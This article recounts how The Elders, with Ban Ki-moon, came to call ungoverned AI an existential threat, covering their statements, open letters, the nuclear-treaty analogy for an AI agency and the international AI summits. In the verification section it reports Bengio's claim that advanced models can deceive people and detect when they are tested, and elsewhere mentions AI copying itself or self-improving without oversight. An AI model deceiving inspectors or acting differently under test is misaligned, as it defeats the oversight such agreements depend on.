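# Ban Ki-moon, The Elders and the call to govern AI as an existential threat

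## Who is Ban Ki-moon, and how did The Elders come to treat AI as an existential threat?

Ban Ki-moon is a South Korean diplomat who served as Secretary-General of the United Nations from 2007 to 2016. In 2017 he joined The Elders, a group of former leaders and human rights advocates that Nelson Mandela had founded ten years earlier. In May 2023, when Ban was one of its two deputy chairs, the group declared that AI poses an existential threat to humanity unless the world regulates it properly. The declaration came out of a board meeting that Ban hosted in Seoul, and he signed it along with the ten other members. In June 2025 he stepped down as deputy chair and became an Elder Emeritus, the group's title for members who have given up full-time duties.

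The Elders use "existential threat" to cover more than human extinction. They did not give AI its own programme until October 2025, four months after Ban stepped back.

### Ban's career

Ban was six when the Korean War broke out. *The UN saved my family, now we must find the courage*, his last newsletter for The Elders, describes how he fled to a mountainside with his family and watched their village burn. UN relief operations then brought food, UNESCO sent textbooks, and troops from member states restored order. He credits the UN with saving his family and his country, and his faith in international institutions seems to have begun with that experience.

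Ban worked on nuclear arms control at several points in his career. According to the United Nations biography from his time in office, in 1992 he was vice-chair of a joint nuclear control commission of the two Koreas, which had just agreed to keep the peninsula free of nuclear weapons. In 1999, as ambassador in Vienna, he chaired the commission preparing the organisation that would monitor the nuclear test ban treaty. As foreign minister from 2004 to 2006, he took a leading part in the 2005 six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, which ended in a joint statement. Neither Korean agreement held, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, the same month the UN General Assembly appointed Ban Secretary-General. By the time The Elders proposed governing AI on the model of nuclear treaties and inspectors, Ban knew such arrangements well and had seen some fail.

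At the UN he put much of his effort into climate change, development goals and women's rights, and he was in office when governments reached the Paris climate agreement. António Guterres succeeded him in January 2017 and is the "UN chief" in most news stories about the UN and AI.

Ban joined The Elders that June. In a welcome published by the group, Kofi Annan, its chair at the time and Ban's predecessor at the UN, said that Ban would bring a valuable perspective from East Asia. According to The Elders' profile, *Ban Ki-moon*, Ban became deputy chair in October 2018 together with Graça Machel, the Mozambican politician and campaigner for children's rights. When he stepped down on 16 June 2025, the group's tribute, *Ban Ki-moon becomes Elder Emeritus*, praised his visits to Israel and Palestine, Ukraine and Myanmar and his advocacy on climate and nuclear disarmament, but did not mention AI.

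He has hardly retired. In April 2018 the members of the Boao Forum for Asia, a conference of political and business leaders that meets every year on the Chinese island of Hainan, elected him chairman of its board, as An (2018), in *Ban elected chairman of BFA*, reported. He still had that title in July 2026, when the organisers of the Shanghai Forum published his speech there, *SHF2026* (2026). Shanghai Forum's *BAN Ki-moon*, an undated profile, adds several other posts:

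- chairman of the Ban Ki-moon Foundation for a Better Future
- co-chair of the Ban Ki-moon Foundation in Vienna, which until December 2025 had the name Ban Ki-moon Centre for Global Citizens, according to the Ban Ki-moon Foundation (2025)
- president of the assembly and chair of the council of the Global Green Growth Institute, an intergovernmental body that promotes low-carbon development
- honorary chair of the Global Center on Adaptation, which works on adapting to climate change

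Most of this is climate and development work. In October 2026 a foundation he leads announced a dialogue in Seoul on clean energy. The programme included AI as part of a topic called "artificial intelligence and digital divides", according to The Korea Herald's *Ex-UN chief Ban-led foundation to hold high-level climate dialogue this week* (2026).

### What The Elders can and cannot do

Mandela launched The Elders in July 2007. He thought a few respected people who wanted nothing for themselves could help with problems that governments were stuck on. Archbishop Desmond Tutu chaired the group until 2013, and Annan then chaired it until his death in 2018. Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland and UN human rights chief, followed. Juan Manuel Santos, a former President of Colombia and Nobel peace laureate, took over from her in November 2024.

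The group has eleven active members, including Helen Clark, a former Prime Minister of New Zealand, and Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former Prime Minister of Norway. It is legally a British charity, and the members are its trustees. They decide what to work on at board meetings held twice a year, so the turning points in the group's approach to AI came at those meetings.

The Elders, as former officeholders, talk privately with heads of government, publish joint statements and open letters, write for newspapers, and lend their names to organisations whose aims they share. It is hard to judge how much this achieves, as their campaign for recognition of a Palestinian state shows. As part of that campaign, they wrote an open letter to the leaders of Britain, France and Canada in June 2025. In July three of them spoke at a UN conference on the subject, the only speakers who did not represent a state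 or UN observer. All three governments announced that they intended to recognise Palestine. The group claims in its *Annual Review 2025* (2026) that its letter "contributed to the political momentum". This may well be right, but the governments had many other reasons to act, and many other people were pressing them.

The members can get a hearing at a level few campaigners reach, but they have no vote in the bodies they address and cannot make governments keep their word. Alistair Fernie, the group's chief executive, wrote in the same review that people often told him in 2025 that moral authority is useless with leaders who don't respect it. Others told him that the world needed the group's moral voice more than ever, and he thought there was truth in both views.

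### The 2023 strategy

In January 2023 The Elders narrowed their work to a few issues. Robinson and Elbegdorj Tsakhia, a former President of Mongolia, went to Washington for the unveiling of that year's Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how near it thinks humanity is to catastrophe. In *On existential threats, political leaders are not doing enough*, Elbegdorj told readers of The Elders' newsletter that they were there to mark the launch of the group's new strategy.

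The Elders' *Strategy 2023-2027* (2023) sets up three programmes on existential threats: the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. A fourth programme covers conflict, which the strategy calls "a threat in itself, and a risk factor for other threats". The members said they kept the list short because they have most impact when their objectives are focused and several of them work on the same issue. They also thought the threats had a common cause, which was that nations "lack the ability or will to manage these risks". Their remedy was leaders who would cooperate and look beyond their own time in office.

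The document mentions AI once, in the pages on nuclear weapons. It lists AI with hypersonic missiles and cyber capabilities as technologies that leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and so make nuclear war by accident or miscalculation more likely. The pages on pandemics warn of engineered pathogens released through war, terrorism or a laboratory leak, but do not connect them with AI. Within five months, The Elders had also linked AI to engineered pathogens.

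### The Seoul meeting

The fullest account of how AI joined the list is *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul*, a newsletter by Ernesto Zedillo, a former President of Mexico. He wrote that the strategy's four subjects topped the agenda. The Elders held a public discussion with the Global Green Growth Institute on how Asia could reach net zero emissions. They urged President Yoon Suk Yeol and Foreign Minister Park Jin to be more ambitious on climate, and they condemned North Korea's attempted satellite launch on 31 May.

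Zedillo then turned to AI, writing that "an additional existential threat has gained ever-greater salience" since the board's previous meeting, in London in October 2022. He did not say what had brought it to the members' attention, but two events may have contributed. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 30 May 2023, while The Elders were gathering in Seoul, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, signed by leading AI executives. At the end of the meeting, The Elders issued a statement that cited this warning and asked for a treaty and a new international AI safety agency.

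Zedillo credited the statement to the group and named no one as its originator. Ban was the host and a signatory, but calling him its author would be a guess, and the press coverage doesn't support it. Kwon (2023), in *The Elders stress intergenerational collaboration in addressing global challenges*, reported on a conversation that Robinson and Ban had with the publisher of *The Korea Times* that week. Kwon attributed to both of them the view that AI could make the climate crisis harder to deal with, but the direct quotations on AI are all Robinson's. She argued that AI would "supercharge" misinformation and undermine elections, and that this would weaken the world's capacity to act on climate. Ban is quoted on carbon neutrality and how far off the Chinese and Indian target dates are.

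For more than two years afterwards, The Elders publicly listed AI as an existential threat but did not include it in their plan of work. Zedillo wrote that they would respond to AI "across our programmes", meaning the existing ones. That July, their policy paper *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) described climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons as "three of the existential threats facing humanity", which left room for others. But The Elders' highlights of 2023 included the strategy and the nuclear paper and left out the AI statement.

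In February 2024 The Elders joined the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, in an open letter that listed "ungoverned AI" alongside the three older threats. But The Elders' *Strategy 2023-2027* (2024), in an edition published the same month, kept the old list of programmes. So did another edition, which dates from early 2025, judging by the officers it names.

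The change came with a mid-term review of the strategy. Four members discussed it with advisers and outside experts in Morocco in July 2025, and in October the board decided to add a fifth programme, on AI. Fernie called this the biggest decision to come out of the review. According to The Elders' annual review, the board added the programme because AI fits the strategy's concern with leadership and international cooperation. Ban took no part in that decision as deputy chair, but he remains associated with the group. In December 2025 he spoke at the UN Security Council and repeated The Elders' proposals for UN reform.

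### Two meanings of "existential threat"

The strategy places existential threats in "a set of threats that put all humanity at risk". The Elders add that some of these threats endanger the very existence of human life, which implies that others may not. Under this usage, an event can count if it harms people everywhere and no country can deal with it alone. The strategy gives COVID-19 as an example of harm already done, though the pandemic killed millions of people without coming close to ending humanity.

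Writers on AI safety usually define existential threats more narrowly. In a 2002 paper that set the term's meaning for much of the field, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. This definition excludes any disaster from which humanity recovers, however many people it kills.

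The choice of definition changes the ranking a lot. Toby Ord, another philosopher, used a definition close to Bostrom's in his book *The Precipice* (2020) and roughly estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. His figures were about 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 for AI whose aims conflict with human ones. These are one author's judgements, and other people's differ widely. Anyone who accepted Ord's estimates would rank AI far above climate change, but Kwon reported in May 2023 that The Elders considered the climate crisis the most pressing threat.

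The strategy also contains the sentence "We are approaching a precipice". A forum post, *Nelson Mandela's organization The Elders backing x risk*, welcomed the document and raised the possibility that the word came from Ord's book. It might have, but "precipice" is also an ordinary word for the edge of a disaster, and the strategy gives no definition like Ord's.

The Elders also take a broad view of how AI could lead to catastrophe. In their Seoul statement, they give the examples of an accidental nuclear launch, a bio-engineered pandemic, and misuse by terrorists and governments. In these examples, AI mostly worsens threats already on their list. Much AI safety writing centres on a different scenario, in which a system more capable than people pursues goals that nobody intended and people can't stop it. The statement's phrase "uncontrolled AI" could cover that scenario, and the members were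 alarmed that company chiefs admit to building systems no one fully understands. But the surrounding sentences are about regulation, so the phrase probably means AI without adequate rules.

The Elders' paraphrase of the Center for AI Safety's warning points the same way. The original sentence included the phrase "the risk of extinction from AI". The Elders paraphrased it as saying that AI is "a societal-scale risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war", leaving out extinction. They may have done this out of caution or only for brevity.

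There is a case for using "existential threat" in the wider sense, because The Elders are addressing presidents and prime ministers. It may make little practical difference to them whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity or all of it, since either would justify a treaty. But used this way, the term no longer helps anyone choose between threats, and readers who know the narrower sense will think the signatories endorsed a claim about extinction that they did not make.

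On *Artificial Intelligence*, the page for their new programme, The Elders treat the AI governance crisis as a failure of political leadership and cooperation, "not a technical challenge". Many AI safety researchers would agree that leadership and cooperation have failed, but would object that the challenge is also technical. They think nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably do what its makers intend, and that good rules could give researchers time to work on this problem but would not solve it.

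## What did the February 2024 open letter say, and what became of its requests?

On 15 February 2024, the day before the Munich Security Conference opened, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter to world leaders about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. All eleven active Elders signed it, including Ban.

The text, which is on the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*, is about 600 words long and blames politics for the danger. The signatories write that the knowledge and resources to deal with these threats already exist, but that too many leaders lack the will or ability to act and settle for short-term fixes. Half the world's adults faced elections that year, so the signatories asked everyone seeking office for "long-view leadership". They broke this down into five habits:

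- thinking past the next election, for the sake of both current and future generations
- accepting compromise and working with other countries
- showing compassion, through policies that treat people as equal in dignity and rights
- upholding international law, and being open and accountable about agreements
- offering hope in a shared future instead of playing on old divisions

Hardly any politician would object to these in public, so they are a poor guide to what the signatories wanted done. In a single sentence near the end of the letter, the signatories asked governments to agree how to pay for the move to clean energy, restart arms control talks, conclude a fair pandemic treaty, and begin building global governance for AI.

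The pandemic request was the easiest to check because governments were already negotiating a treaty and had set a deadline of May 2024. The climate request was less specific in the letter than in the launch announcement. The announcement, as published by Look to the Stars, referred to financing the transition away from fossil fuels, but the letter never mentions fossil fuels.

### The two sentences on AI

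The body of the letter mentions AI only twice, and the phrase "ungoverned AI" comes from the summary printed above it. The first mention follows a warning that some of the four threats endanger the very existence of life on earth. The signatories then add that they "do not yet know how significant" the emerging risks of AI will be. They therefore list AI among existential threats without saying how bad it could get. The Elders had been more definite in Seoul less than nine months earlier.

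The second mention is the request that governments "start to build the global governance needed" to make AI a force for good and not "a runaway risk". The signatories name no agency, treaty or limit on development. Both organisations thus left out their main demands from 2023. The Elders had wanted a treaty and an international safety agency, and FLI had called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

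The most likely reason is that they wanted a wide coalition. A climate campaigner or a former trade official can sign a sentence about making AI a force for good without taking a view on how dangerous the technology is or whether anyone should slow it down. But nobody can tell whether a government has complied with such a sentence. Any country that had sent a minister to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 could claim that it had started complying before the letter came out.

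When a letter makes a specific demand, it is at least easy to see if the demand fails, as it did with FLI's pause letter. TechSpot noted in its report on the 2024 letter that AI companies had not slowed down after the pause letter and that many had sped up.

The long-view letter's vague wording probably drew a wider variety of signatories, but it does not seem to have drawn more of them. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 2,672 signatures for the letter, 31,810 for the pause letter, and 134,015 for a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The comparison is rough, since the other two appeals were about AI alone and had different publicity.

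### Who signed

The Elders (2024) published a selection of fifty names, and the variety is real. Besides the active Elders and two emeritus members, it includes:

- the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour
- Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads FLI, and three others connected with the institute
- former heads of government such as Gordon Brown of Britain, Julia Gillard of Australia and Oscar Arias of Costa Rica
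- climate figures, from Christiana Figueres, who ran the UN climate negotiations, to young activists such as Vanessa Nakate of Uganda and Luisa Neubauer of Germany
- Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Charles Oppenheimer, whose grandfather directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs
- business people and artists, among them Richard Branson, Paul Polman, Annie Lennox and Peter Gabriel

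Branson and Gabriel are patrons of The Elders, and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege became an Elder the following month.

The long-view letter was mostly an appeal to people in power from people who had left power or never held it. None of its fifty signatories was a head of government at the time, though Muhammad Yunus, the founder of Grameen Bank, became one six months later, when he took charge of Bangladesh's interim government. None ran a leading AI company either. The closest was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. By contrast, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was one of more than 300 people who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 warning, as Fortune (2023) reported.

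Counts of the letter's prominent co-signatories vary. The launch announcement said over 100, while Duncan's *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity*, published the same day, said more than 130. A month later, Ban's newsletter for the group, *We need to see an urgent change of direction in global decision-making*, said over 150. These figures are consistent with a list that was still growing around the launch.

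The public could also sign the letter. The Elders' annual review, *Long-View Leadership for Long-Term Threats* (2024), put the total number of public signatures at nearly 4,000, but FLI's page showed 2,672 in 2026. The Elders may have included signatures collected elsewhere, or FLI may have later removed some that it could not verify. Neither has explained the difference, so the lower figure is safer to use.

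### The press, and the objection to the list

Many editors presented the letter as a warning about AI. The headline of Nunwick (2024), *AI could pose ‘grave danger’ to the world, warns open letter*, applied the signatories' words about all four threats to AI alone. Business Insider's headline, *Richard Branson and Oppenheimer's grandson among those warning about future AI risks* (2024), also left out the other three. A Futurism headline, preserved by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Oppenheimer’s Grandson Signs Letter Saying AI Threatens “Life on Earth”*, went furthest. It nearly reversed what the signatories wrote, since AI was the only threat whose size they said they did not know.

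Not every outlet followed this pattern. Duncan, in *The National*, gave the four threats equal weight. edie, a news site for sustainability professionals, did not mention AI and wrote about climate, pandemics, conflict and disinformation, though the letter does not discuss disinformation. Outlets seem to have picked out whatever their readers already followed. FLI's pause letter, which several reporters mentioned, had also made the institute famous for one subject, AI.

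The best-known criticism of listing AI with climate change and nuclear war predates this letter. The Distributed AI Research Institute, a group that studies harm from AI, published it in response to FLI's pause letter and circulated it again when the Center for AI Safety issued its warning. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, the group argued that the harms are "real and present" and come from the acts of people and companies. It wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. On this view, talk of future catastrophe distracts from the people AI is already hurting. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that it would be reckless either to address only present harms or to ignore them.

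The long-view signatories took much the same position as Hendrycks and asked leaders to address "both current concerns and long-term risks". This answers the charge of neglect in principle. But they named no present harm from AI, although they named one for each of the other threats: a changing climate, a pandemic that killed millions, and wars in which people have openly raised the use of nuclear weapons.

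Tegmark responded to another complaint, that warnings like this are "doomerism". He told CNBC, in a report reposted as Newsio's *Richard Branson and Oppenheimer's grandson urge action to stop AI* (2024), that people have usually made technology safe by learning from mistakes, inventing the fire extinguisher after fire and seatbelts after cars. He thinks this stops working once a technology is powerful enough for a single mistake to be terrible. In his view, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI all need what he called "safety engineering", the kind of planning that went into the moon landings, where engineers worked out in advance what could go wrong.

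Tegmark's argument is a decent reason for grouping the threats by the kind of caution they need, but it doesn't support the letter's claim that the knowledge to address them already exists. Hinton, who signed the letter, had said something close to the opposite about AI. Fortune (2023) reported his view that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. He said you could "just stop burning carbon" to address climate change, but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". If Hinton is right, climate policy mostly lacks political courage, while AI policy also lacks a worked-out remedy.

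### The films and the money behind them

The Elders and FLI followed the letter with a campaign that ran through 2024. Mary Robinson and Tegmark wrote a joint article for *Le Monde* in March. A series of short films, one on each threat, followed in September. The AI film features Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Kate Kallot, whose company Amini works on Africa's shortage of environmental data, according to The Elders' *Long-view leadership*.

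The campaign material for the films was much more specific than the letter. The key messages on AI in The Elders' *Long-View Leadership Digital Partner Pack* (2024) include a warning that people are on the way to building systems that exceed human abilities, "with no guarantees on what internal goals they might have". This is the loss-of-control worry familiar from AI safety research. The pack also says that legislators should set red lines and that developers should have to prove their systems don't cross them. Its two examples of what a system must not do are copying itself and advising terrorists on building weapons. An outsider could check whether a government had adopted a rule of this kind.

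The next joint text, The Elders' *Intergenerational Call to Action* (2024), did not include red lines. The twelve Elders at the time and eight younger experts and activists issued it on 20 September 2024, at an event in New York before the UN Summit of the Future. Ban is among its named co-creators. On AI, the group asked for regulation based on principles, for AI that addresses problems such as climate change and poverty before serving corporate profit, and for every state to have the means to build its own AI.

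They supported the call with a poll of over 10,000 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. In it, 65% backed strong international governance of AI, 60% saw AI as a potential threat to jobs, security or truth, and 76% agreed that climate change was the greatest threat. The questions differed, so these figures don't properly rank the threats, but they don't suggest that the public shared the headline writers' priorities.

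FLI, which co-published the letter, also funded part of the campaign around it. Future of Life Institute's *The Elders* (2025) records a recommended grant of $294,160 for the Long-View Leadership project, well under a tenth of The Elders' 2024 income of £3.6 million. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Leadership on Existential Threats* lists another $258,871 for events and communications on the same four threats, and Packard Foundation's *The Elders Foundation* (2023) lists $150,000 for a campaign and a symposium. The Elders' position on AI dates from Seoul, before this campaign began, so the money probably did not create it.

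### Pandemics, arms control and climate finance since the letter

What governments did or failed to do next on these three subjects can't be attributed to the letter, because all three had timetables that long predated it. Governments had agreed in 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and in 2015 to set a new climate finance goal before 2025. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia already had a fixed end date.

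The pandemic request came closest to success. Negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline, and that August Gro Harlem Brundtland published an article urging heads of government to take up the matter themselves. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but governments left the hardest issue to a later annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and in return manufacturers would set aside some of their vaccines, tests and treatments for the WHO to distribute. The signatories had asked for an "equitable" treaty, and much of its equity depends on this exchange. The annex was due in May 2026 and is still unfinished. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is adopted, so the treaty is not in force. Late in 2026, The Elders' *Open letter to G20 leaders* (2026) urged governments to step up their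 response to an Ebola outbreak in Africa.

Nuclear arms control has weakened since the letter. The New START treaty, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place. Russia had already suspended its participation a year before the letter. The Elders had one smaller success, though it did not bring nuclear powers into negotiations. In October 2024, at the request of the Irish and New Zealand governments, Ban publicly backed a UN resolution for a new scientific study of the effects of nuclear war. The resolution passed a committee vote with 144 states in favour and three against.

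Governments did agree on climate finance, at the COP29 summit in Baku in November 2024. Rich countries agreed to lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. Developing countries had pressed for about $1.3 trillion a year, and the deal left open how much would come from public budgets and how much from private lenders, which was a large part of what the signatories had wanted governments to settle. In the 2024 review, Fernie called the group's efforts on both climate finance and the pandemic treaty "ultimately disappointing". The climate appeal continued in the autumn of 2026, when Brundtland (2026), in *The climate crisis will not wait for the world's geopolitics to improve*, urged leaders to show courage at the next summit, in Turkey.

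## What have The Elders asked governments to do about AI?

The Elders' most specific request on AI is still their first. In the statement of 31 May 2023 that closed the Seoul meeting, which Ban signed, The Elders called for a treaty to set up an international AI safety agency. They also described how to start:

1. A country, or a group of countries, makes a request through the UN General Assembly.
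2. The International Law Commission, 34 legal experts whom the Assembly elects, drafts a treaty.
3. The treaty creates the agency.

Any country can start this process and none can veto it, but it is slow. The Commission only writes a draft, which governments then have to negotiate, and the resulting treaty binds only those that ratify it. The International Criminal Court came about in much this way. Trinidad and Tobago raised the idea in the General Assembly in 1989, the Commission finished its draft in 1994, governments agreed a treaty in 1998, and the court came into being in 2002. At that pace, an AI agency requested in 2023 would open in 2036, but no government seems to have made the request.

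The members wanted an agency because they thought separate national responses would not be enough, and because no existing international body had both the mandate and the expertise. They were worried about accidental nuclear launch, engineered pandemics and deliberate misuse, and also about democracy, human rights and equal treatment. They rejected the approach governments had mostly taken to the internet, which was to let companies build first and to regulate them later. They wrote that the possible consequences of AI were too catastrophic for the industry to "be left to self-regulate".

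The Elders did not say what powers the agency should have, such as whether it should inspect laboratories, license AI models or only publish standards. They named the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model, which is the best guide to what they had in mind.

### The nuclear bargain

Under the NPT, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises it, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accept IAEA safeguards.

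Under those safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that the amounts on site match the declaration. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits, and environmental samples and satellite images can reveal undeclared activity. If something is wrong, the IAEA's board can refer the country to the UN Security Council, but the board can't force a government to do anything. In Iran's case, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), inspectors identified violations but the consequences took decades to arrive.

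Mary Robinson explained the appeal of this model in the interview Kwon reported from Seoul. She argued that countries had forgone nuclear weapons because they would get civil nuclear energy. (The published quotation says they had forgone "nuclear energy", which must be a slip.) Likewise, she said, countries affected by AI but not responsible for it should get fairer digital access.

The NPT is a looser parallel for AI than it sounds. Under the treaty, the same countries receive the benefits and accept the limits. Most of the countries Robinson had in mind could not build a leading AI model, so they have little to give up. The limits would have to fall on the United States, China and their companies, but a treaty copied closely from the NPT would be strictest with the countries furthest behind in AI. The NPT let five nuclear powers keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate, and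 it does not require them to accept the inspections that other members must.

### Can inspectors count AI?

The most common objection to the nuclear model is about verification. Inspectors can count centrifuges, measure the make-up of uranium and detect traces of it. Someone who tests an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability, but can't prove that it lacks one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* concludes from this that an "IAEA for AI" risks copying the institution without the evidence it depends on. The problem may be getting worse, because an AI model, unlike a centrifuge, could behave differently when inspected. Johnson reports in *From AI to 'killer robots'* that Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that advanced models had proved able to deceive people and to tell when they were being tested.

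Copying is also a problem. A finished model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download.

Defenders of the model reply that this is true of the finished product but not of how companies make it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points to the hugely expensive equipment and energy that developers need to train a leading AI model, both of which inspectors could monitor. The chips are a good place to start, since fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). In the simplest scheme it describes, which resembles nuclear inspections, governments report where their AI data centres are and how many chips each one holds, and inspectors visit to check that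 a random sample of the chips is there.

Chips are still harder to police than uranium. They give off no radiation, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, so border detectors will not catch smuggled ones. Chips sold before tracking began would be hard to find. Developers also keep learning to get the same ability out of fewer chips, so any treaty threshold would need regular revision.

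The analogy therefore seems sound for training new, very large models but weak for everything after that. An agency that counted chips could know who was able to build the next leading system, and could perhaps hold them to agreed safety rules while they built it. It would have little control over a model whose weights were already in circulation. This matters for the dangers The Elders list, because a terrorist group is much more likely to misuse an existing model than to train one.

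Another difference is that private companies lead AI development, whereas the states that negotiated the NPT controlled the programmes they were bargaining over. A treaty could deal with this in two ways. An agency could inspect companies and data centres itself, as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. Or it could certify governments, checking that each one regulates its companies properly, much as the UN's civil aviation body audits national regulators. Governments would find the second easier to accept, but it depends on their willingness to regulate. The Elders have not said which they prefer.

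### The summits, and the end of the request for an agency

Others had proposed an international AI agency before The Elders did, including the legal scholar Simon Chesterman in 2021 and the AI experts Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel in April 2023. The idea briefly seemed to have momentum, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed it within two weeks of the Seoul statement, but governments did not follow. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds "no appetite for anything remotely as elaborate" as the IAEA, and notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, does not mention an agency.

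Governments put more of their effort into the AI summits, a series of meetings outside the UN that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The figures below come from *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a study of the summits.

| Summit | Who endorsed the declaration | Notable absences | Mentions of "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | 15 |
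| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China, India, Russia | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain | 6 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | none among the main AI powers | 0 |

In mid-2024 The Elders published a comment on the Seoul summit by Robinson, then their chair. Sixteen AI companies had made safety promises there that nobody could enforce. Robinson welcomed the collaboration at the summit, "particularly between the US and China", but objected that the commitments were voluntary. She wanted binding rules agreed by the whole world, and she repeated the 2023 call for an international safety body. The Elders do not appear to have issued a statement on the Bletchley, Paris or New Delhi summits.

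Her praise for cooperation between the United States and China is a bit puzzling, since China did not endorse the Seoul declaration. She may have been thinking of the talks on AI that American and Chinese officials had held in Geneva a week earlier. She also cited SB 1047, a California safety bill, as an encouraging sign, but the governor vetoed it that September.

Robinson ended by hoping for "bold and ambitious" proposals from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts Guterres had appointed. Its September 2024 report recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small AI office inside the UN, but no agency.

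The Elders accepted this. The Elders (2024) issued a new statement on 21 October, which Ban signed as deputy chair. They still called AI without proper global governance an existential threat and wanted enforceable regulation. But they praised the summit series, welcomed the advisory body's idea that the UN should play "a connecting role" between existing efforts, and did not mention an agency or a treaty.

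The Elders gave no reason for leaving the agency out. Most likely, the Compact had just given them something real to defend, and asking for an agency that governments had passed over would have made them less effective in defending it. There was also a good case for putting inclusion first. The advisory body had found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of the seven international AI initiatives it examined outside the UN. But a body that connects other people's efforts does not inspect anyone, and the October statement proposed no other means of inspection.

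### The 2026 call and the argument about present harms

Seventeen months later the emphasis had changed again. On 27 March 2026, a date given by Austin (2026), in *Mandela’s Legacy in Action*, five Elders and eleven outside experts published a call to action, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. Ban was not among the signatories. They singled out three areas:

- militaries that put commercial AI into weapons too early, which they said was already enabling violations of international law
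- mass surveillance, discrimination and political disinformation
- the electricity and water that data centres use

The signatories asked for a more inclusive global dialogue in which the UN has an essential role, but they proposed no agency or treaty. In one sentence of the passage on military use, they wrote that biological, chemical and nuclear risks "could be catastrophic", but they did not use the word "existential".

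This wording seems to be a response to critics of FLI's pause letter, who had complained that it neglected present harms. Campaigners repeated the complaint on the first day of the Bletchley summit, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They accepted that the most advanced models might be dangerous, but wanted governments to start with harms already supported by a decade of evidence, such as discrimination and failures of privacy and security. They thought this would also help with worse dangers later, because a society without working laws and regulators today would be unprepared for them.

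Two of the people who signed that communiqué, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake, also signed The Elders' call in 2026. In 2023 they insisted that safety was more than a scientific matter for the laboratory. The Elders largely accepted that criticism, and the 2026 signatories wrote that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". Bengio and Stuart Russell, from the other camp, who both worry about people losing control of AI, signed as well.

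The history of the summits gives some reason to doubt that a focus on existential risk blocked rules on present harms. By New Delhi, governments had dropped "safety" from the declaration altogether, but they did not replace it with the enforceable laws that the Bletchley campaigners wanted. According to Singh and colleagues, the text favoured voluntary, industry-led measures, and the meeting's theme was spreading the use of AI. Both camps seem to face the same obstacle, which is that governments don't want to bind their companies.

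The Elders also kept existential threats in their work. Their AI programme page gives "AI-enabled nuclear and biological weapons" as examples, which again ties the term to dangers already on their list. They want governments "to work towards a global norm-setting body". This is the closest the programme comes to the 2023 agency, but it is much weaker, since a body that sets norms need not check whether anyone follows them. They make a firmer request on weapons, asking governments to conclude a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

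Juan Manuel Santos, the group's chair, and fellow member Denis Mukwege went further in July 2026, when they signed the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) at the Vatican. Its signatories called for a "coordinated slowdown" of advanced AI development, with shared means of verification, and for a treaty against reckless use of AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. They also said that nobody should let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement unless people can monitor and stop the process. In his speech there, *AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity*, Santos said that no existing nuclear agreement takes account of AI.

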